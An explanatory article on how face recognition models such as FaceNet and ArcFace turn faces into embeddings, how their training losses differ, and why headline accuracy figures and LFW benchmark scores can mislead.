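# Face recognition accuracy: how models such as FaceNet and ArcFace are compared, and where the figures mislead

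## How face recognition software decides that two photographs match

Face recognition software compares photographs and estimates whether they show the same person. Phones use it to unlock for their owners, airports use it to check travellers against their passport photographs, and police forces use it to search collections of mugshots for an unknown face. Early systems in the 1960s needed a person to mark the features of every face by hand. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) dates the first fully automatic system to 1973, when Takeo Kanade built it. For decades afterwards, engineers chose what to measure, such as the distances between features or the texture of small patches of skin. Since the 2010s they have mostly used deep neural networks, programs whose internal settings a training procedure adjusts using large collections of labelled photographs.

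Two of the best-known face recognition models are FaceNet, which a team at Google published in 2015, and ArcFace, which researchers at Imperial College London and the InsightFace project published in 2018. Strictly, ArcFace is a training method, but people also use the name for any network trained this way. Each model turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The rest of the system compares the embeddings of two photographs to decide whether they match.

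### From photograph to embedding

*DNN-based Face Detection And Recognition*, a page of documentation by Wang and Feng for the free software library OpenCV, gives working code for the whole procedure. A face detector first scans the photograph. For each face, it returns a rectangle and the positions of five landmarks: the two eyes, the tip of the nose and the two corners of the mouth. If the detector finds no face, the program stops with an error message and makes no comparison. If it finds several, the program uses the first on the list and ignores the others. This is harmless in a demonstration, but with a photograph of a crowd the program may compare the wrong person's face.

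Testers need to count photographs that fail at this point. The international standard for biometric testing, which iTeh Standards' *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* summarises, measures these failures separately from matching errors, as failure-to-enrol and failure-to-acquire rates. A developer who leaves such photographs out of a test without saying so will probably get a flattering score, since a face that is hard to detect is likely to be hard to match as well.

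The software then aligns the face by rotating, scaling and shifting the picture until the landmarks sit close to fixed positions, and cuts out a small square. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) used squares of 112 by 112 pixels. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) cut tightly round the face and adjusted only its size and position.

Part of a model's reported accuracy comes from the code that crops and aligns the photographs before the model processes them. Schroff and colleagues tested FaceNet on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a public collection of 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people. With a fixed crop from the centre of each photograph, the network judged 98.87% of pairs correctly. Adding a face detector and extra alignment raised this to 99.63%, which removed about two thirds of the errors.

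The network takes the crop and computes the embedding, a list of 128 numbers in FaceNet and 512 in ArcFace. Training has adjusted it so that photographs of one person give similar lists and photographs of different people give dissimilar ones. da Hora (2026), in *Frankenstein in the Pipeline*, calculates how much data an ArcFace system discards. A surveillance scene of about 2 million pixel values becomes a crop of 12,544 pixels, then 512 numbers, then one score, then a yes or a no. Her compression ratio of roughly 4,000 to 1 applies to the whole scene; from the aligned crop to the embedding, her own figures give about 25 to 1. She thinks it is wrong to treat closeness between such lists as identity, however low the error rates fall, and accuracy figures can't settle that argument.

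Kim and colleagues point out that the network blends every visible cue, including scars, expression and age, into one list. None of the 512 numbers in it stands for a single feature such as the width of a nose, and it is difficult to tell which cues contributed to a given match, they note.

Embeddings from two different models are not normally comparable. Schroff and colleagues had to train a second network on a mixture of old and new embeddings before they could compare its output with the first network's. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) fits a conversion between models on 70% of the people in a data set and tests it on the other 30%. Without such a method, an agency that changes its model has to compute a new embedding for every photograph in its database.

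### Cosine similarity and distance

An embedding is easiest to picture as an arrow, in a space that has 128 or 512 dimensions instead of the usual three. When two arrows point in nearly the same direction, the faces count as similar. The usual similarity score is the cosine of the angle θ between them:

cos θ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products, and ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

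FaceNet uses distance instead: the square of the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the tips of the arrows, so that a small number means similar faces. The two scales look unrelated, but FaceNet forces every embedding to have length 1, and the cosine formula divides the lengths out anyway. For arrows of length 1, expanding the square gives

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2(a · b) = 2 − 2 cos θ

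For example, two vectors with two entries instead of 512 could be a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Their cosine is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, which corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees. Their squared distance is 0.4² + 0.8² = 0.8, which equals 2 − 2 × 0.6.

Squared distance therefore runs from 0 to 4 and ranks pairs in the reverse order of the cosine, so neither scale is more accurate. Some software, however, uses the unsquared distance, which causes trouble. Wang and Feng's sample code accepts a pair at a cosine of 0.363 or a distance of 1.128. These cut-offs agree only if 1.128 is unsquared, since its square and 2 − 2 × 0.363 are both about 1.27. Schroff and colleagues illustrate FaceNet with a cut-off of 1.1 on the squared scale, which is a cosine of 0.45. This is quite a different rule from Wang and Feng's, although 1.1 and 1.128 are nearly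 equal. Schroff and colleagues also give a cut-off of 1.242 for LFW, but call it only an L2 (Euclidean) distance. If that figure is already squared, it corresponds to a cosine of 0.38, and if not, 0.23. Anyone copying a cut-off from a paper needs to check which scale it is on.

### The threshold

In the last step, the software reports a match if the similarity score is at or above a threshold that someone has to choose. *City Sentinel* (2026), a surveillance system, uses ArcFace embeddings and reports a match above a cosine of 0.35. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), a system for finding missing people in crowds, also uses them but requires 0.72. Two photographs that score 0.6 would match in the first system but not in the second. Neither threshold is part of ArcFace itself, although the two systems may run differently trained copies of it, in which case their scores are not strictly comparable.

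A cosine of 0.35 can be a high score, and it does not mean a 35% chance that the person is the same. It can be high because two arrows that point in random directions in 512 dimensions are nearly always close to a right angle, with a cosine within about 0.1 of zero. The arrows for real faces are not random, however. For one of their networks, Deng and colleagues measured the angle between each LFW photograph and the average of that person's photographs, and the mean was 28 degrees. The mean angle between one person's average and the nearest other person's was 67 degrees. A workable threshold lies somewhere between those two angles.

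Deng and colleagues found that differences in pose and age widen the angle between two pictures of the same person, which shifts the best threshold. For example, Wang and Feng list a threshold of 0.363 and an accuracy of 99.60% for the OpenCV model on LFW, but 0.212 and 94.80% on CFP-FP, a test set that pairs frontal views with profiles. Each accuracy was measured at a different threshold, whereas a system in use usually has to apply one threshold to all photographs.

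### False matches and false non-matches

Two images of the same person make a mated pair, and images of two different people make a non-mated pair. A match is the software's decision that two images show the same person, whether or not the pair is actually mated. The trade publication Biometric Update explains that the older terms "false acceptance" and "false rejection" blur this distinction. For example, if someone applying to register truthfully says they are not yet in the database, a false match leads the system to reject them.

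The two error rates at a threshold T are:

- false match rate (FMR) = non-mated pairs scoring T or more ÷ all non-mated pairs
- false non-match rate (FNMR) = mated pairs scoring below T ÷ all mated pairs

Many papers call FMR the false accept rate (FAR) and report the true accept rate (TAR), which is 1 − FNMR. The table applies three thresholds to ten pairs with invented scores.

| Score | Pair | Threshold 0.30 | Threshold 0.40 | Threshold 0.60 |
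|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | mated | match | match | match |
| 0.71 | mated | match | match | match |
| 0.64 | mated | match | match | match |
| 0.52 | mated | match | match | false non-match |
| 0.45 | non-mated | false match | false match | no match |
| 0.38 | mated | match | false non-match | false non-match |
| 0.31 | non-mated | false match | no match | no match |
| 0.18 | non-mated | no match | no match | no match |
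| 0.07 | non-mated | no match | no match | no match |
| −0.04 | non-mated | no match | no match | no match |
| | FMR | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| | FNMR | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Raising the threshold can only remove matches, whether true or false, so FMR falls or stays the same and FNMR rises or stays the same. Lowering both rates at once requires changing the scores, with a better model or better photographs.

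Which error matters more depends on how the software is used. Patrick Grother, who runs the face recognition tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gave GCN (2018), a technology news site, two examples. When a phone fails to recognise its owner, the owner tries again, but a false match lets a stranger unlock the phone. In a search for a suspect, a false match can lead to a false accusation, and a false non-match means the system misses someone whose photograph is in the database.

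Measuring a low FMR takes a great many pairs. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* chose its threshold of 0.72 using 200 pairs. On those pairs, 93% of the matches the system reported were correct, and it found 81% of the mated pairs, an FNMR of 19%. If half the pairs were non-mated, those figures imply about 6 false matches per 100 non-mated pairs, though with so small a sample the true rate could easily be half or double that. NIST's tests commonly set the threshold for an FMR of one in a million, which is too low to check with 200 pairs.

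### Why "99% accurate" has no fixed meaning

In the table above, the software judges eight pairs out of ten correctly at every threshold. Its accuracy is 80% throughout, while its FMR goes from 40% to zero. In general, if a fraction p of the test pairs are mated,

accuracy = 1 − [p × FNMR + (1 − p) × FMR]

Two systems can each be 99% accurate on equal numbers of mated and non-mated pairs when one has a false match rate (FMR) of 1.9% and a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 0.1%, and the other has an FMR of 0.1% and an FNMR of 1.9%. Over a million non-mated pairs, the first would produce 19,000 false matches and the second 1,000.

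The mix of pairs in a test distorts the accuracy figure as much as the threshold does. A system with a false match rate of 0.1% and a false non-match rate of 20% is about 90% accurate when half the pairs show the same person. When only one pair in a hundred does, the same system at the same threshold is 99.7% accurate, though it still misses a fifth of the matching pairs. A program that always answered "different people" would be 99% accurate on that second test.

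Published results for a single network can vary widely. Deng and colleagues report that their largest ArcFace network judged 99.83% of LFW pairs correctly. On IJB-C, a harder collection of stills and video frames, it matched 95.6% of pairs showing the same person, at a threshold that wrongly accepted one in 10,000 pairs showing different people. On a third collection, Trillion-Pairs, it matched 78.6% at a threshold that wrongly accepted one in a billion. A salesperson could truthfully quote any of these figures. The stricter thresholds can't account for the whole drop, because the photographs also differ between the tests.

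Grother says in the GCN article that no single percentage can state the accuracy of a face recognition algorithm. A usable statement gives one error rate at a fixed value of the other and specifies the kind of image. For example, Biometric Update reported in March 2026 that an algorithm from the company Iris ID had an FNMR of 0.0108 at an FMR of 0.000001 on pairs of border-crossing photographs. This means the algorithm misses about one mated pair in 93 at a threshold that lets through one non-mated pair in a million.

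### Verification, identification and guessing someone's age or sex

Verification, or one-to-one matching, compares a single pair of photographs. At a passport gate, for example, the software compares an image of the traveller's face with the photograph in the passport. Identification, or one-to-many matching, compares one image (the probe) with every image in a database (the gallery) and ranks the gallery images by similarity. Each extra comparison is another chance of a false match, so a search is more likely to produce one than the false match rate (FMR) for single pairs would suggest.

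Kim and colleagues further divide identification into closed and open searches. In a closed search, the operator assumes that the person is in the gallery and only wants the most likely candidates in order. In an open search, the person may be absent, so the system needs a threshold that allows it to return nobody. Without one, a ranked list always has somebody at the top, even if the right person is not in the gallery. NIST recommends judging systems at a working threshold for automated uses such as aircraft boarding, where false positives must be rare and staff seldom step in. It contrasts these uses with police investigation after an event.

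Software that guesses age or sex from a face needs only one photograph and doesn't compare it with any other. NIST has separate test programmes for recognition (who is in an image) and analysis (what can be told about it), and *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports the age-estimation results separately. The EU's AI Act, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, also has separate definitions for biometric verification, biometric identification and biometric categorisation, which covers systems that assign people to categories from their biometric data. If an age estimator is four years out on a face, that error doesn't show how often a matching system would confuse that person with someone else.

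## How FaceNet, ArcFace and later models are trained

Two networks can each turn a photograph into a list of 512 numbers, called an embedding, and still score the same pair of faces quite differently. Much of the difference comes from training. A new network has random internal settings, so its embeddings mean nothing. The training procedure feeds it a batch of labelled photographs and computes a number called the loss, which is high when the embeddings are bad. It then shifts every setting slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Deng and colleagues trained ArcFace on 5.8 million photographs in 180,000 such steps, using 512 photographs at a time, so the network processed each photograph about 16 times.

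SphereFace, CosFace, ArcFace, MagFace and AdaFace are mainly names for different loss functions. The loss is used only during training, so an ArcFace network and a CosFace network can have the same structure, run on the same code, and differ only in their learned weights.

### FaceNet and the triplet loss

Schroff and colleagues trained FaceNet on triplets, which are groups of three photographs: an anchor a, a positive p that shows the same person, and a negative n that shows somebody else. The anchor should be closer to the positive than to the negative, with some room to spare. If f(x) is the embedding of photograph x, the loss for one triplet is

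max(0, ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + α)

The margin α is 0.2, and training lowers the sum of this loss over many triplets. Suppose the squared distance from anchor to positive is 0.5. If the negative is at 0.9, the sum inside the brackets is −0.2, so the loss is zero and the triplet has no effect on the network. A negative at 0.6 is further away than the positive, but by less than the margin, so the loss is 0.1. A negative at 0.4 is closer than the positive, and the loss is 0.3. A margin of 0.2 in squared distance is equivalent to 0.1 in cosine similarity.

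This loss only compares distances within a triplet. Photographs of one person can spread out, for example from frontal view to profile, as long as other people's photographs stay further away. Schroff and colleagues preferred this to an earlier loss that pulled all of a person's photographs towards a single point. The drawback is that the loss does not set one distance that separates mated from non-mated pairs for everybody, so the threshold has to be chosen by testing afterwards.

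Most triplets are useless for training. A batch of 1,800 photographs that includes 40 of one person has 1,560 ways to choose an anchor and a positive for that person and 1,760 possible negatives, which makes 2.7 million triplets. As the network improves, more of these have a loss of zero. The network would learn fastest from the hardest triplets, but searching the whole training set for them isn't feasible. Schroff and colleagues also warned that mislabelled and badly photographed faces would dominate the selection. For example, a photograph filed under the wrong name looks like a very hard positive.

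FaceNet instead searched for triplets within each batch. A batch held around 1,800 photographs, with about 40 of each selected person plus some random faces. FaceNet used every anchor and positive pair in the batch and matched each with a difficult negative. Always taking the hardest negative could make the network collapse early in training and give every face the same embedding. To avoid this, FaceNet used "semi-hard" negatives, which are further from the anchor than the positive is, but by less than the margin. In the example above, the negative at 0.6 qualifies, while those at 0.4 and 0.9 do not.

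Schroff and colleagues tried embeddings of 64, 128, 256 and 512 numbers, found no statistically significant difference in accuracy, and chose 128. A longer embedding therefore doesn't necessarily mean a better model. Each of the 128 numbers can be stored in one byte without loss of accuracy, so a face takes up 128 bytes.

Google trained FaceNet on a private set of between 100 and 200 million face images of about 8 million people. Training took 1,000 to 2,000 hours on a cluster of ordinary processors. Nobody outside the company could repeat this, and the "FaceNet" models that people download are reimplementations trained on other data. Google itself used the name for several networks, from one with 140 million parameters to one with 4.3 million for use on a phone. In a Google test, the best network matched 89.4% of mated pairs and the smallest matched 51.9% at the same false match rate (FMR).

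### Training by classification

The main alternative to triplets is to treat each person in the training set as a category and train the network to assign every photograph to the right one. Schroff and colleagues objected that this is indirect, because developers have to hope that embeddings that are good for identifying known people will also work for comparing strangers.

For this task, developers add a final layer to the network. It holds one list of numbers W for each person in the training set, as long as the embedding x. Multiplying W and x entry by entry and adding up the products (plus an adjustable constant b) gives a score called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the loss is

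−ln( exp(z) / Σ exp(zⱼ) )

where z is the logit for the correct person and the sum runs over everyone in the training set. The loss is near zero when the network gives the correct person a probability near 1. After training, developers throw the final layer away and keep the part that computes embeddings.

Classification doesn't require a search for good triplets, because every step compares each photograph with every person in the training set. But the final layer grows with the number of people. At 512 numbers per person, it holds about 44 million numbers for 85,000 people and 512 million for a million people. Deng and colleagues split the layer across eight graphics processors so they could train on a million people.

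Ordinary softmax also fits badly with how systems later compare faces, because the cosine score they use depends only on the angle between embeddings. The softmax logit equals ‖W‖ ‖x‖ cos θ + b, where θ is the angle between the embedding x and the class weight vector W, so the network can raise it by making the embedding longer without turning it closer to W. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018) point out in *CosFace* that easy photographs end up with much longer embeddings than hard ones, which weakens the pressure to improve the angle.

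The remedy is to drop the bias b, fix the length of every weight vector W at 1 and rescale every embedding to a fixed length s. The logit is then s cos θ, where θ is the angle between the embedding and W. Each W acts as a centre, a direction around which the embeddings of one person's photographs should cluster.

The scale s has to be fairly large. A cosine can't exceed 1, so with s = 1, 85,000 people and all the wrong centres at right angles, even a perfectly placed photograph would get a probability of only 0.003%. Wang and colleagues derive a minimum for C people and a target probability P:

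s ≥ ((C − 1)/C) × ln( (C − 1)P / (1 − P) )

For 85,000 people and a probability of 99%, this comes to about 16. Both they and Deng and colleagues used 64.

Fixing the lengths is not enough by itself, and in a test by Deng and colleagues it lowered accuracy on pairs with large age gaps from 92.3% to 88.7%. The loss still only requires a photograph to be nearer to its own person's centre than to anyone else's, so a photograph can meet that condition while lying far from other pictures of the same person.

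### Margins in SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace

Margin losses make the training task harder than the task the network performs in use. They lower the logit for the correct person, so the loss gets close to zero only when a photograph's embedding lies well inside that person's region.

In *SphereFace*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2017) multiplied the angle for the correct person by m, replacing cos θ with cos(mθ). They usually set m to 4, so a photograph 80 degrees from the nearest other centre must lie within 20 degrees of its own. They chose 4 because they wanted the widest angle between two photographs of one person to be smaller than the narrowest angle between photographs of different people. They showed that this needs an m of at least 2 + √3, or about 3.73, for two people, and at least 3 for many people with evenly spaced centres.

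SphereFace was awkward to train. The cosine of 4θ starts to rise again once θ passes 45 degrees, so Liu and colleagues had to replace it with a piecewise function that keeps decreasing. Deng and colleagues describe the training as unstable and say it relied on mixing in the ordinary softmax loss.

Another problem is that the gap between two people shrinks as their centres get closer. It is (m − 1)/(m + 1) times the angle between the centres, or three fifths of that angle when m is 4. Centres 70 degrees apart therefore have a gap of 42 degrees, while those of two lookalikes 20 degrees apart have a gap of only 12. Wang and colleagues criticised the method for giving the smallest margin to the people who are hardest to tell apart.

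CosFace instead subtracts a constant m from the cosine, so the logit for the correct class is s(cos θ − m). Accuracy on two test sets improved as m rose from zero to about 0.35, the value CosFace kept. Training failed when m was above 0.45.

ArcFace adds a constant to the angle. Its loss for one photograph is

−ln( exp(s cos(θ + m)) / [exp(s cos(θ + m)) + Σ exp(s cos θⱼ)] )

where θ is the angle to the correct centre and the sum runs over the angles θⱼ to all the other centres. Deng and colleagues set s to 64 and m to 0.5 radians, which is about 28.6 degrees.

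Without a margin, a photograph 60 degrees from its own centre has a logit of 64 × cos 60° = 32. ArcFace computes the logit as if the angle were 88.6 degrees, which gives 64 × 0.0236, or about 1.5. If the training set contains 85,000 other people and the photograph is at right angles to all their centres, each of them has a logit of 0 and adds exp(0) = 1 to the sum. In this example, the correct person's probability without the margin is only about one part in a billion short of 1. The loss is practically zero, so training does almost nothing to move the photograph closer to its centre, although 60 degrees is a wide angle. With the margin, the probability is about 0.005% and the loss is 9.8. The network can lower this loss only by narrowing the angle, and the probability doesn't reach 99% until the angle is about 47 degrees. Real centres are not all at right angles to the photograph, and the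 nearer ones make the task harder.

The table gives the correct person's logit under each method. The SphereFace row uses a simplified version by Deng and colleagues, with a multiplier of 1.35.

| Loss | Logit for the correct person | At 60° | At 30° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax with fixed lengths | 64 cos θ | 32.0 | 55.4 |
| SphereFace (simplified) | 64 cos(1.35θ) | 10.0 | 48.7 |
| CosFace | 64 (cos θ − 0.35) | 9.6 | 33.0 |
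| ArcFace | 64 cos(θ + 0.5) | 1.5 | 33.3 |

ArcFace is by far the strictest loss at 60 degrees, but at 30 degrees it is almost the same as CosFace. Deng and colleagues report that angles start near 90 degrees and end near 30 during ArcFace training, so by the end the two losses treat a typical photograph in much the same way. This probably helps explain why the resulting models are so similar. With the same network and training set, ArcFace beat CosFace by 0.02 percentage points on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) and by 0.6 on a test with large age gaps. The LFW gap is about one of the test's 6,000 pairs, in a comparison run by ArcFace's own developers, and is no reason to prefer one loss to the other. ArcFace beat a triplet loss by more, with leads of 0.55 points on LFW and 5.2 on the age-gap test. Adding a triplet term to ArcFace did not consistently improve accuracy.

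The methods also used different training data. SphereFace was trained on 494,414 public photographs of 10,575 people. CosFace's larger set had about 5 million photographs, some from a private collection, of more than 90,000 people. ArcFace used 5.8 million photographs of 85,000 people. The loss function therefore accounts for only part of the difference between two published models.

### Embedding length as a sign of image quality

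ArcFace applies the same margin to a sharp portrait and to a photo too blurred for anyone to recognise the person. Two later losses vary the margin according to the embedding's length before rescaling.

Meng, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *MagFace*, made the margin grow with the length. In the setting that worked best in their tests, the margin is 0.4 radians at a length of 10 and rises in a straight line to 0.8 at a length of 110:

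m(a) = 0.4 + 0.004 (a − 10)

where a is the length. By itself, this would push the network to make every embedding short, because a short embedding gets a small margin and thus a lower loss. Meng and colleagues therefore added a second term, 35 × (1/a + a/110²), which falls as the embedding gets longer. The two terms pull in opposite directions. For a photograph close to its own centre, a larger margin costs little, so the balance settles at a long embedding. For one that is far from its centre, the balance settles at a shorter length. They proved that, under certain conditions, the best length rises steadily as the photograph gets closer to its own centre and further from the others.

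The length therefore becomes a measure of how recognisable a face is, without anyone having to label photographs for quality. In the IJB-C test set, images with a length of about 15 were very noisy or showed no visible face, those at about 28 were usually profiles, and those at about 35 were clear frontal views. The margins varied only from 0.46 to 0.53 in the best setting.

Meng and colleagues tested embedding length as a measure of photograph quality by discarding the photographs with the shortest embeddings and computing the false non-match rate (FNMR) on the rest. In most comparisons, the FNMR fell faster as they discarded more photographs than it did with the other quality measures they tried. A system can use the length to reject a poor photograph before searching with it, or to give better photographs more weight when it combines several of the same person.

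Kim, Jain and Liu (2022), in *AdaFace*, use the length as a measure of image quality without training the network to make it one. They found that the length already reflects quality to some extent in networks trained with margin losses. In a sample of 1,534 training images, the correlation between length and a standard image-quality score was 0.52. This is a moderate correlation, so the length will misstate the quality of many individual photographs. Yet when they used the quality score itself in place of the length, the results were slightly worse.

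AdaFace converts each length into a quality indicator q between −1 and 1. It subtracts the average length of recent embeddings, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies by 0.33 and cuts off anything beyond −1 or 1. The extremes thus lie about three standard deviations from the average. The logit for the correct person is

s( cos(θ − mq) − m(q + 1) )

with m = 0.4. For the poorest images q is −1 and the formula becomes ArcFace's with a margin of 0.4. For average ones q is 0, which gives CosFace. For the clearest ones it is s(cos(θ + margin) − constant) with a negative angular margin, −0.4, and a constant of 0.8.

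This is meant to control how strongly each photograph changes the network. When the network gets a photograph badly wrong, the size of the change is proportional to a factor derived by Kim and colleagues, which simplifies to sin(θ + g)/sin θ, where g is the angular margin.

| Loss and image | Angular margin g | Push at 60° | Push at 100° |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, any image | 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.79 |
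| AdaFace, poorest images | 0.4 | 1.15 | 0.85 |
| AdaFace, average images | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AdaFace, clearest images | −0.4 | 0.70 | 0.99 |

AdaFace gives a very hard photograph, such as one 100 degrees from its own centre, more influence than an easier one if the image is clear, because the network can learn from it. It gives a hard photograph less influence if the image is poor, because the face may be unrecognisable. A network trained to fit such images will pick up on other cues, such as clothing colour or image resolution, that don't help with new photographs.

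The MagFace paper says that ArcFace gives too much weight to hard and noisy photographs, while the AdaFace paper says that it gives too little to hard ones. The figures in the table suggest that each is partly right. ArcFace reduces the push from a very hard photograph by about a third compared with a moderately hard one, whatever its quality. This reduction is too small to neutralise an unrecognisable face, and it also weakens the push from a clear photograph that is hard for a good reason.

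AdaFace also allows developers to blur, crop and recolour some training photographs. This improved its results on low-quality images but slightly worsened those of CurricularFace, an earlier loss that puts more emphasis on hard photographs as training goes on. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that AdaFace treats a clear but mislabelled photograph as a hard, useful example and so gives it extra influence. The gain over ArcFace also depends on the training data. On IJB-C it was 0.9 percentage points with ArcFace's own training set, but 0.2 with a newer one.

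### Models used as baselines in 2026

Since then, the losses have changed less than the networks. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues, 2026) still lists ArcFace, MagFace and AdaFace as the latest loss functions, and builds its own method on ArcFace. ArcFace compares photographs with centres during training, whereas a system in use compares photographs with one another, so the paper adds a second loss that compares embeddings directly, as FaceNet's did. This loss pulls each photograph's embedding towards those of the same person in the batch and pushes it away from those of different people. The push is strongest for the most similar faces, which are the most likely to cause false matches. In one version, the loss pushes away only the ten most similar faces from the same demographic group.

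*Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (Hurtik and Sochor, August 2026) uses four main recognition models in its benchmark of image compression: ArcFace, TopoFR, LVFace and EdgeFace. The last three, together with KP-RPE, show the main directions of recent work.

- **KP-RPE** (2024) changes the network. It is an addition to vision transformers, which cut the picture into patches and compute how much each patch should draw on every other. KP-RPE makes this depend on where the patches lie relative to landmarks such as the eyes and mouth. The network then copes better when the software has aligned the face badly.
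- **TopoFR** (2024) changes the loss and keeps a conventional convolutional network, which builds up its description of a face from small neighbouring areas. An extra term encourages the embeddings to keep the overall arrangement of the original images, and the training gives more weight to hard photographs.
- **LVFace** (2025) changes the size and type of network and the order of training. It is a large vision transformer that still learns by classification, but in stages. Early on, it compares each photograph with only a sample of the other people in the training set, and later with all of them.
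- **EdgeFace** (2023) changes the size. It is a small network for phones and other devices with little computing power, and combines convolutional layers with the patch comparisons of a transformer.

Smaller networks can be less accurate. In Hurtik and Sochor's benchmark, a small version of EdgeFace was the weakest of the four main models. The same change to an image can also affect networks' embeddings differently. When Hurtik and Sochor shrank face images to 112 by 112 pixels, most models' embeddings barely changed, with a cosine above 0.99 between the old and new versions. For the large LVFace model the cosine was 0.90, a turn of about 26 degrees, compared with less than about 8 degrees for most of the others. An agency that switches to such a model should check the model's expected image size before reusing existing face crops.

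## Reading the published accuracy scores

Papers on new face recognition models usually include a table with one row per model and one column per public test set. The percentages in a column can be the share of all pairs that the model judged correctly, or the share of mated pairs (two images of the same person) that it matched at a fixed false match rate (FMR). Some columns are based on 6,000 comparisons and others on millions.

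### The Labeled Faces in the Wild protocol

One column is nearly always Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW). Huang, Ramesh and colleagues set the rules for this test in *Labeled Faces in the Wild* (2007). They took news photographs from the web and kept only faces that an automatic detector had found, so there are few side views. From these they drew 6,000 pairs in ten groups, called folds, each with 300 mated and 300 non-mated pairs. For a mated pair, they picked a random person with at least two photographs, and then two of that person's photographs. For a non-mated pair, they picked two random people and one photograph of each. The test uses 7,701 photographs of 4,281 people, according to *Unconstrained Still/Video-Based Face Verification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016).

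To score a model, the tester finds the threshold that works best on nine of the ten folds, applies it to the tenth and records the percentage of pairs the model judges correctly. The tester does this ten times, leaving out a different fold each time, and publishes the mean of the ten percentages. Huang and colleagues also ask for the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the ten percentages divided by √10. FaceNet's best threshold was the same in nine rounds and slightly higher in the other.

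Testers choose the threshold on nine folds and score the tenth, which keeps them from fitting the threshold to the pairs they score. But all ten folds contain the same kind of photograph and the same even mix of matching and non-matching pairs, so the threshold still suits the test unusually well.

LFW also puts each person in only one fold. In *What is a Goldilocks Face Verification Test Set?*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024) built two test sets and measured the effect of letting pairs of the same person fall into different folds. Average accuracy rose by 0.20 percentage points on one set and 0.23 on the other, more than the gap between most recent models on LFW.

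Huang and Learned-Miller (2014), in an update to the LFW rules, sorted results into six categories by the training data that developers may use. Modern models fall into the most permissive category, "unrestricted with labeled outside data", which allows any labelled photographs from elsewhere as long as they show nobody from the LFW test folds.

### Converting percentages to errors

With 6,000 pairs, each pair accounts for one sixtieth of a percentage point. FaceNet's 99.63% therefore means about 22 wrong pairs, and ArcFace's 99.83% means 10. A second table by Deng and colleagues lists ArcFace at 99.82%, which means 11 wrong pairs.

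Error counts this small leave a model's true accuracy uncertain. If each pair were an independent trial, the 95% confidence interval would be 99.69% to 99.92% for a model that made 10 errors, and 99.44% to 99.77% for one that made 22. The intervals overlap slightly, but this doesn't settle whether ArcFace is better than FaceNet, because both models were tested on the same pairs.

A fairer comparison uses only the pairs that one model got right and the other got wrong. If the two models had no errors in common, ArcFace got 22 of these pairs right and FaceNet got 10. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 5% of the time. If ArcFace and FaceNet shared five errors, the split would be 17 to 5, and the probability of one at least that uneven would be about 2%. ArcFace was probably the better model on photographs like these.

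On LFW, a lead of five pairs or fewer can never be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Suppose one model gets five pairs right that another gets wrong, and the reverse never happens. The probability of such a one-sided result between equally good models is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. The smallest lead that can be significant is six pairs, or 0.10 percentage points, and the lead usually has to be larger because each model gets some pairs right that the other gets wrong.

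Wu and colleagues trained networks with five loss functions on each of three training sets. All fifteen networks scored between 99.73% and 99.82% on LFW, or between 16 and 11 errors. By this rule, these scores can't establish that any of the networks is better than another. The rule is also a little generous, because some photographs appear in as many as 12 pairs, so the pairs are not independent.

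### Wrong labels in LFW

Some of the remaining errors come from mistakes in the test itself. The *Labeled Faces in the Wild* (LFW) home page lists seven pairs in the scoring folds that are labeled as the same person but show two different people, although its text still gives the number as six. For example, the photographs filed under "Jim OBrien" show two men, so two pairs are mislabeled. LFW's creators have left the errors in place so that new scores can be compared with old ones, and they ask users not to correct them.

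Seven of the 6,000 test pairs are wrongly labelled, so a model that judged every pair correctly would score 99.88%. To score higher, it would have to agree with some of the wrong labels. Up to seven of ArcFace's 10 errors could be due to these labels, leaving as few as three real errors. FaceNet's developers checked the model's errors and found that five of the 13 mated pairs it had rejected were wrongly labelled.

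Learned-Miller, Huang and colleagues (2016) surveyed LFW results, counted more than 50 papers that had improved on earlier scores, and noted that some results were approaching 100%. Hurtik and Sochor (2026) call LFW uninformative for current models and measure errors on their own data instead.

### False match rates too low for LFW to measure

A perfect LFW score would show, at 95% confidence, only that a model's false match rate (FMR) is below about 1 in 1,000. The test has 3,000 non-mated pairs (pairs of different people), and a model with a true FMR of f has a probability of (1 − f)³⁰⁰⁰ of making no false match in them. This probability falls to 5% when f is about 0.001. In general, a test with no false matches in n independent pairs gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n. Showing that the FMR is below one in a million would take about three million non-mated pairs without a false match.

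The LFW threshold is also far from what a secure system would use. It maximises accuracy on an equal mix of matching and non-matching pairs, with false matches and false non-matches weighted equally. FaceNet's 22 errors included 13 false non-matches, which leaves about nine false matches, an FMR of roughly 1 in 330. At an airport gate, that rate would let through about one in 330 impostors using a random stranger's passport.

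Researchers can get more comparisons from the same photographs. *A Light CNN for Deep Face Representation with Noisy Labels* (2015) also describes a larger protocol, with about 47 million non-mated comparisons in each of ten rounds, but comparing about 9,700 photographs with one another gives that many. One unusual photograph then takes part in thousands of comparisons, so the 3/n limit becomes too optimistic.

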